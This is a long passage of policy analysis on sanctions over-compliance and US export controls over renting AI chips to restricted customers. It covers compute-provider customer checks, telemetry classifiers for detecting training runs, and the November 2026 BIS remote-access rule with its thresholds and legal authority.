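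OFAC could have demanded up to about $404 million from Microsoft. It settled for under 1 percent of that, partly because Microsoft had reported the violations itself. In 2020, Amazon paid $134,523 for violations with a legal maximum of over $1 billion. If the formula uses Microsoft's $3.3 million instead of the $200 million, the expected loss drops to about $50,000 per customer. A provider that expected no greater loss would refuse almost no one who rents AI chips in quantity.

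Penalties for breaking export controls have been larger. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. BIS said the penalty was more than twice the profit on the sales. A fine of twice the profit deters a firm only if it expects to be caught more than half the time.

Companies fear losing supply more than they fear fines. In April 2018 BIS barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within about a month ZTE announced it had stopped its main business operations. It agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the ban lifted. A foreign compute provider that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips has reason to worry more about a ban like ZTE's than a fine like Microsoft's.

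Banks have faced harsher penalties than cloud companies. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payments for a year. So fines alone would probably produce less caution in cloud companies than the evidence from banking suggests. The large American cloud companies seem cautious, but they also have government contracts and reputations to protect.

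### Lawful customers who lose service

The best measurement of over-compliance again comes from banks. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU barred some large Russian firms from raising new credit in the West. Lending to most other Russian firms remained legal, in any currency. Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025), in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, found that the dollar's share of banks' claims on Russia still fell from 65 percent to 25 percent by 2021, while the euro's rose from 20 percent to 45 percent.

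The increase in euro lending came entirely from firms that were not under sanctions, so evasion does not explain it. Even banks based outside the sanctioning countries moved away from the dollar. Garofalo and colleagues attribute the shift to strict liability in dollar clearing, which made lenders fear that a correspondent bank might refuse a legal payment. Dollar loans to Russian borrowers came to cost about half a percentage point more than comparable euro loans.

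In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) found that where sanctions expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks in those countries also lost connections to Western networks. Sanctioned banks often kept some access through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries.

Exporters behave similarly. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2025) compares Turkish affiliates of Western multinationals with other Turkish firms between 2021 and 2023. Its estimates imply that, after the invasion, exports of unsanctioned goods to Russia fell by about 17 percent for the affiliates and rose by about 24 percent for the other firms. The data end in the month of Biden's order, and the affiliates may have worried more about their reputation than about the Treasury.

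Digital services follow this pattern too, though it has been measured less there. Access Now's *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023) reports that people in Sudan still had trouble using app stores and could hardly get paid apps, although the United States had lifted most of its sanctions in 2017. Many technology companies suddenly left Russia in 2022, which isolated human rights defenders there. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, warns that people who lose ordinary services turn to pirated software or platforms their government monitors.

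In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, a large Indian refiner 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara and its contract was with an American supplier. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law and had withheld data and software that Nayara had paid for. Microsoft restored the services within about a week of the suit and said it was discussing service continuity with the EU.

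EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries and staff, so the company was not necessarily being overcautious. But the speed of the reversal suggests it had more discretion than a clear prohibition would have left it. A refinery that pays for office software is also a small customer compared with the European market, as the formula would predict.

The other well-known case concerns the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

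These accounts are compatible. Khan was on the SDN list but the court was not, so a company under American law had to stop serving him but could keep serving his employer. Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether it or the court closed the account. Closing it was compliance with sanctions law, not over-compliance. It still alarmed European governments, because an American order had led to the closure of an official's email account at an international court on their territory.

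### What the sender loses

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had promised in April 2025 that the company would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But the International Criminal Court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body, and the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services under European control. These sums are small compared with the European cloud market. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15 percent of it and the three largest American providers about 70 percent.

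Export controls also hurt domestic suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls did not target, which is over-compliance by sellers of goods. The report found no evidence that the suppliers made up for these losses by finding new partners at home or in friendly countries.

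A sender that uses its hub for sanctions can also drive business away from it. Garofalo and colleagues estimate that before 2014 the United States and its allies had some form of control over nearly all foreign bank claims on Russia, through the banks' nationality or the dollar. By the end of 2021 the share had fallen to about 74 percent. The shift continued in trade after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) found that the renminbi's share of invoices for Russian imports rose by 33 percentage points in two years, and they name the perceived threat of secondary sanctions as one of several causes.

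American officials have defended over-compliance. When banks became more cautious about any business with Russia, Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, said this was "exactly what we wanted", according to bne IntelliNews' *US claims sanctions success*. On this view, over-compliance is part of how sanctions work. The government has too few investigators to examine every payment, and banks that refuse doubtful ones do some of the screening for it. The argument is fair when the target is a country's war economy. It is harder to make when the people affected are Sudanese app users, and harder still when the government wants to stop one AI developer but let lawful companies nearby keep renting American chips.

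The sender can write exceptions for such people. The United States widened its exceptions for internet services in Iran in 2022, after Mahsa Amini's death in police custody set off protests. Access Now considers the wider exceptions a step forward because they reassure companies that a service is legal. But companies still do not have to offer it, and a customer who brings in very little revenue may not justify the legal work.

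The erosion of the hub has so far been mostly local. Matvos and Neiman find that shifts from the dollar to the yuan are minimal on average outside the most heavily sanctioned economies. The United States now threatens foreign banks over Cuba too. CSIS expects most European firms with small Cuban interests to give them up rather than risk their access to dollars, even though EU law may protect firms that refuse to comply.

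Cloud providers might find it easier to leave than banks do. Tan expects the burden of vetting users to fall largely on them, raising their costs and lowering their revenue, and some foreign data centers may then prefer Chinese chips that come without vetting requirements. When he wrote in May 2026, China had a severe shortage of AI chips for export, which limited that choice. The United States can therefore demand a lot from foreign providers while the shortage lasts, but greater demands increase what those providers would gain from a Chinese alternative.

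## What a compute provider can see and cut off

A compute provider already holds much of the information it would need to vet its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers collect, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small companies. A provider usually knows a customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the devices and IP addresses used to log in. It may also hold identity documents. Its billing records show which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. To keep the machines running, it measures their power draw and the traffic between them, and some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code, training data or model.

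A provider tends to have better evidence of how large a job is than of who ordered it. A customer can give a false name or log in through another country, but it can hardly alter the bill, because the provider itself counts the chips and the hours.

### Estimating the size of a job

The formula for training time can be turned around to estimate how much computing a customer did:

total operations = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

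The bill lists the number of chips and how long the customer used them, and the chip's maker publishes its peak speed. The provider has to measure or assume the utilization. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips running for 146 days, 40 percent utilization gives 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Even without knowing the utilization, the provider can calculate an upper limit by assuming 100 percent, which no real job reaches. In this example, that limit is about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations.

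Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". Using it, they estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That seems too high, because at the peak speed used above, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 would reach the threshold. A provider that checked only customers with 60,000 chips or more could miss runs that the order covered.

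The upper limit covers everything the customer did with the chips. The same number of operations could come from one large training run, fifty small ones or several months of answering users' requests.

### Telling training from other work

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange results in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. A provider can look for these signs in its power and traffic measurements, or train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort jobs.

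Heim and colleagues cite classifiers from 2022 that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a test on more varied hardware, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and took readings such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, catching 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other jobs. It was less accurate when a customer disguised training in a way it had not been trained on, and its accuracy on the hardest of these cases was between 43 and 87 percent.

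Even with the better figures, the classifier would raise many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs. The classifier would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 other jobs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by first looking at how many chips each customer rents. Few customers rent tens of thousands, and the provider can ask each of them what the chips are for. Heim and colleagues suggest using a classifier to check the customer's answer and inquiring further if the result is unclear.

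However, no classifier can determine whether a training run is lawful. Most large training runs are lawful, and whether one breaks a sanction usually depends on who the customer is.

### From the first proposals to the rules of 2026

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, crediting the idea to Microsoft and earlier researchers. At the time, American cloud companies could legally rent advanced AI chips to customers without verifying their identities.

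Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set a threshold for computing use, measured in total operations. Providers would identify the customers above it, keep records, report customers that matched a high-risk profile and refuse those the government named. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, who they thought would turn to China's own chips or to providers elsewhere. They also argued that renting chips gives a government more control than selling them, since a provider can shut off a rented chip at any stage.

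Heim and colleagues developed this into a broader role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would verify what their largest customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules. The scheme would also cover domestic developers, since an American company could just as easily produce a dangerous model.

The US government took up part of the idea on January 29, 2024, when BIS proposed a rule for American companies that rent out servers and other basic computing infrastructure. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule combined parts of Biden's AI order with a January 2021 order against foreign hackers who use American servers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes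 Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department could also have imposed "special measures", meaning prohibitions or conditions on particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

The trade group i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm many companies, as well as users who care about data privacy. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

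The privacy objection applies most strongly to the proposal's breadth. A rule against hackers has to cover very small customers, because a hacker may need only one cheap server, but a scheme for AI training can ignore them. For a customer that rents 10,000 chips, an identity check costs almost nothing compared with the bill. Heim and colleagues themselves warn, however, that if one country acts alone, customers may move to providers in countries with looser rules. A narrower scheme would still face this problem, because large customers have the most reason to move.

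In February 2026, two years after the proposal, an online database of federal rules still listed no final version (FR Tracker, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). President Trump had rescinded the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting large training runs. In November 2026, BIS's remote-access rule revived customer checks by tying them to the sale of chips to foreign data centers. The 2024 proposal would have started with American providers and covered foreign companies only as their resellers.

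### Resellers, divided jobs and hidden owners

When a provider sells through a reseller, it can see how many chips are in use but may not know who is using them. Microsoft had this problem with some of the software sales that OFAC fined it for. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers too. Such checks help only if the reseller is honest or the provider audits it, and a reseller may be reluctant to expose a customer who provides most of its income.

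A developer can also divide a job among several providers. If four providers each supply a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations, each sees only 2.5 × 10²⁵. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that training methods that need less communication between chips have made this considerably easier, and that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information. Egan and Heim foresaw that antitrust law might deter competing providers from sharing information about customers, and they asked the government for guidance on what it would allow. A lower threshold would catch more divided jobs, but it would also bring more lawful customers under scrutiny.

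How serious this weakness is depends on how well training works across distant sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, small by the standards of leading developers. It is still unclear whether this method can keep up with training in a single large data center. If it can, large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade, according to the review.

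Technical measurements do little to uncover hidden ownership. A customer may be a properly registered company in Singapore that has genuine documents and pays its bills, but whose shareholders are nominees, people who hold the shares on someone else's behalf. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns or controls a company. Providers can afford such reports for the few customers who rent chips on a large scale. The reports can still fail to identify a developer with money and good lawyers, particularly if its own government helps to conceal the ownership.

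### Operators that run their own chips

Everything so far assumes that an honest provider manages the machines. Some companies supply only a building, electricity and a network connection, and the customer brings its own chips. These companies can measure the customer's electricity use but probably cannot see what each chip is doing. A developer that owns both the chips and the building has no provider. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to companies that use their own computing power. They also warn that a developer and a provider with close financial ties both have an incentive to make false reports.

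In these cases a regulator cannot rely on readings from the chips' own software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator who controls the software can falsify them. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Their classifier detected training under the most difficult disguise between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once they added a further test.

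*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) trained a detector to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. On one H200, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, an inspector would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour and would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

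An inspector could instead put one power meter on a whole data center. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. Using simulated power data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training this way, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found escaped detection in 13 percent of day-long runs, but in small-scale training it required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. Other equipment with a similar power cycle can also trigger the detector.

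These sensors make it possible to check an untrusted operator, but someone has to install and guard them. A foreign operator is unlikely to allow that unless its government orders it to or its chip supplier makes it a condition of sale.

### Checking where the chips are

A chip's location is easier to determine than its workload. To check the location, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be across the border in Malaysia but not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can also cause a delay.

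Nvidia's system, Fleet Intelligence, combines such delays with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips and will let Nvidia verify their identity and location during BIS inspections. Nvidia will also inspect chips in person after delivery. It has not disclosed what happens to providers that don't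 comply.

Location checks are useful against smuggling but not against remote access, because a Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia remotely while the chip stays where its owner said it would be. Finding that developer still requires checking the provider's customers.

Finding a chip in the wrong country does not give Nvidia or anyone else the power to stop it. In August 2025, some politicians and commentators wanted exported chips to have "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. Nvidia refused, arguing that hackers could exploit the switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports.

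### Stopping a job and recovering a model

A cloud provider can stop a job by closing the customer's account, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible because providers do it routinely. Providers can also reduce a customer's computing power while they investigate. But they cannot currently recognize a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so they may not notice if a customer they have cut off returns under another name with the same model.

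The ability to stop a job is also useless without a legal basis or a reason to act. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit US legal authority requiring a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because the customer might misuse it later.

A late cutoff may do little to stop a training run, because developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model so that they don't lose all their progress in a breakdown. Suppose a provider discovers the 146-day run on day 140 and closes the account. If the developer has a recent copy elsewhere, only about 4 percent of the work remains, and 1,000 similar chips could finish it in 60 days. If the provider had closed the account on day 10, the same 1,000 chips would have needed almost four years.

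Closing a developer's account after training cannot recover a model the developer has already copied elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 27 minutes. Providers meter outgoing data and might notice the transfer, but an encrypted model looks like any other large encrypted file. Even if the provider deletes its own copy, the developer can run another on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

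## Rules on renting computing power to restricted customers

Until November 2026, American export law rarely gave a cloud provider a reason to close a customer's account, even if it could identify the customer. BIS first took the view that computing capacity is a service outside the export rules in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners using software on American servers, as long as they could not download it.

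The advice became important for AI after October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of the best AI chips to China but did not restrict rentals.

### From the 2023 rule to the guidance of May 2026

BIS first acted against Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, required sellers to get a license to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as Country Group D:5.

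The rule covered chips "for" such a company. As National Law Review (2026) points out, it did not expressly address whether this included chips that a Malaysian company bought, kept in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese company by the hour. Many providers assumed that such chips were not covered.

President Biden's administration tried a much broader approach in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and approved data centers. It would also have put the parameters of some advanced closed models under export control. This would have further limited rentals, because a customer who trained such a model on rented chips would have needed a license to move it to their own country. Models with published parameters would have been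 exempt from this control.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced under the new administration that it would not enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS instead issued the warning about training models for Chinese military or weapons uses and advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Neither step stopped providers from renting chips to ordinary Chinese companies.

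Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The applicant must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS therefore already required information about who would rent a chip, but only when the chip was going to China.

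Oddly, under the January policy, a Chinese company might get a license to put H200s in a data center in Shanghai, but BIS still applied a presumption of denial if the company wanted to put the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia.

Exporters were by then unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied to the best chips, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a section of the regulations that BIS later said it would not enforce. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement had applied all along. BIS did not mention rentals in the guidance, and it told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips because of it.

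### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its remote-access rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own rules, and WilmerHale takes the disclaimer as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing this one.

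The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a license to supply advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives customers from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. A customer counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. No license exceptions apply, but BIS decides on applications case by case, so it can approve a rental it considers harmless.

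Splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up customers' access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the links are only digital. Operators also cannot rely on the exemption that lets foreign products contain a small proportion of American parts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control still applies to a chip inside any foreign machine.

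The license requirement also applies after the chips are sold. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and rents them to a company from China two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The operator needs a license for that transfer, even if someone else imported the chips. Foreign data centers run by American companies have to comply too. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that when the sale itself needs no license, suppliers must still tell buyers about the requirement.

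A license is also required when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted one. Otherwise a Chinese developer could have a Singapore company rent the chips and train the model for it.

#### What a seller has to know

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking about a data center's know-your-customer checks, which must cover both direct and indirect ownership. If a data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before proceeding.

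The presumption makes companies that already do business with data centers responsible for checking who uses them. Nvidia or Dell can ask a Malaysian data center for its customer list as a condition of sale, but an American inspector may have no right to enter the building.

The law firms describe the covered customers differently. Most refer to where a company has its headquarters, while Jones Day also includes companies that people or entities in a covered country own or control. The difference matters for a company with its headquarters in Singapore and a majority owner in Beijing. A data center operator clearly has to ask about the owner. It is less clear whether the owner brings the company under the limit, though BIS wrote the ownership check to stop companies from escaping through restructurings and spinoffs. Its suspended Affiliates Rule would have used a fixed 50 percent ownership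 threshold for companies on its lists.

#### Recommendation systems, existing customers and five countries

BIS exempted data centers that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", a program that ranks or suggests products or content to users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption lets Chinese online shops and video platforms keep using foreign data centers for their ordinary business. The system must do nothing else, and a program that generates new content does not qualify. But companies that run large recommendation systems often develop language models too, and training either kind keeps many chips busy. A provider that sees only power and traffic readings may have trouble telling which one a customer is training.

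Data centers that already supplied "significant" computing power to covered customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the same threshold of 12 million TPP. The exact meaning hardly matters for Tencent's deal with its Japanese provider, because the 15,000 B200 chips in that deal have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the threshold.

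The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users there unacceptable. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without this license, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. Section 744.24 still applies to the American company.

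The Commerce Department can add countries to the five. Legal 500 reports that BIS is also preparing other penalties for evasion, such as import restrictions and placement on the Entity List.

### How much computing the threshold allows

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The limit falls between 757 and 758 of these chips:

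757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer chips. A data center would exceed the limit with 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or with five racks of 72 B200s each. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each would also exceed it. Each of these servers draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so all 95 need about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to start examining data centers more closely. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit.

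In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s finished a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 146 days. At the same 40 percent utilization, 757 H100s would need 1,932 days, or about 5.3 years. Newer chips would not help much, since 333 B200s have almost the same combined TPP. The H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so if the developer could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, it would take about 2.6 years.

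A run of this size is therefore impractical below the threshold, but a developer with 757 H100s could finish one a tenth of the size, or 5 × 10²⁴ operations, in a little over six months. It could also use the chips for experiments, fine-tuning or answering users' requests. But the limit seems to apply to all of a data center's covered customers together, so four Chinese companies that rented 200 H100s each there would exceed it.

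A developer could try renting just under the limit from several operators. To get 10,000 H100s this way, it would need 14 unlinked data centers. If it then connected them for a single training run, they would start to look like the linked data centers that BIS counts as one. It is less clear what happens if the developer connects them using its own software and none of the operators knows about the others. Presumably each operator could then truthfully say it did not know it was over the limit.

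### The older 50 percent test and Nvidia's demand

BIS says that the 2023 rule already required a license when a covered company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than 50 percent of the computing power. On this reading, some data centers in Southeast Asia had been receiving chips unlawfully for three years while their owners thought the business was legal. BIS recommends that companies that broke the requirement report themselves.

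Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier data centers contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with what BIS said at the time. In 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. Its May 2026 guidance on the same 2023 requirement did not mention rentals or a 50 percent test. The word "for" can have the meaning BIS now gives it, since a data center built to serve one Chinese company is in some sense for that company. But it is difficult to see how an operator could have worked out the 50 percent figure.

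Nvidia reportedly imposed a similar condition of its own in the summer of 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia's sales staff told cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China. The staff gave this instruction verbally, and it applied worldwide but only to future contracts. In its public statement, Nvidia did not mention a percentage and said that US policy encouraged clouds built on American chips to win business wherever they could.

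Reports differ on what the 51 percent refers to. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes it as a share of the provider's services, while Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A provider could meet one version and fail another. For example, if it charged Chinese customers more than others, they would account for a larger share of its revenue than of its GPUs.

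Nvidia's reported demand, the older test and the new threshold can give different answers for the same data center. Three imaginary data centers outside the United States, all with H100s, show how:

| Data center | Older 50 percent test | New 12 million threshold | Nvidia's demand, counted in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, 600 rented to one Chinese company | License needed | Below the limit | Not met |
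| 1,000 chips, 200 rented to each of three Chinese companies | Unclear | Below the limit | Not met |
| 10,000 chips, 4,900 rented to one Chinese company | Does not apply | More than six times the limit | Met |

The second case is unclear because the wording WilmerHale quotes refers to a single company as the main user. In the third, a provider that carefully followed Nvidia's instruction would still need a license from BIS. A percentage cap limits how much a provider depends on Chinese customers, but unlike the fixed threshold, it lets the amount of computing those customers receive grow with the data center.

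For a small provider, Nvidia's demand may still be the harder one to meet. A cloud company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough international customers outside America. A provider with 1,000 chips and mainly Chinese customers would have to replace some of those customers or stop buying from Nvidia, even if a lawyer had told it that its rentals were legal.

### Data centers inside the United States

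Section 744.24 restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, as National Law Review explains, so it does not cover chips that an American company installs in a Virginia data center. A Chinese developer that may rent at most 757 H100s in a Malaysian data center without a license could therefore rent 10,000 in an American one, if no other restriction applies to the developer.

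Renting to restricted customers may be less of a problem than it sounds, because the US government has more control over American data centers. The provider is subject to American courts, the chips cannot be diverted to China, and the government can order the provider to stop if it finds the legal authority. Egan and Heim preferred renting to selling for much the same reason. But monitoring customers does not in itself slow their training, and providers have no general duty to identify customers, since the government never finalized the customer-identification rule it proposed in 2024.

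In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, a bill on renting computing power from American providers. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill is a modest response to what its sponsors describe as a major loophole.

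In the November rule, BIS also deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. That control would have applied when a foreign customer trained a model in Virginia and downloaded it, because the download is an export even if the rental is not.

### Whether Congress has given BIS this power

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. Computing time is not obviously an item, and BIS itself had advised that selling it involves no export. Critics can therefore argue that BIS is exceeding the authority Congress gave it.

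The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to American technology much as it controls physical exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security urged Congress to pass the bill, WilmerHale reports, so it apparently thought it needed a new law. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

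The Senate had not voted on the bill by mid-November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that the bill had waited there for more than ten months and that the Senate had about 31 days left before it adjourned. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

But an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an older law means, because an agency may ask for a clear power to avoid lawsuits over an unclear one. BIS also wrote section 744.24 as a condition on the supply of chips, not as a ban on selling computing time. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item. For example, a seller may need a license for an ordinary pump if it knows the pump is for a chemical weapons plant. BIS takes the same view of chips used in a data center that serves Chinese developers,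 calling the control "a logical extension of existing controls" in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

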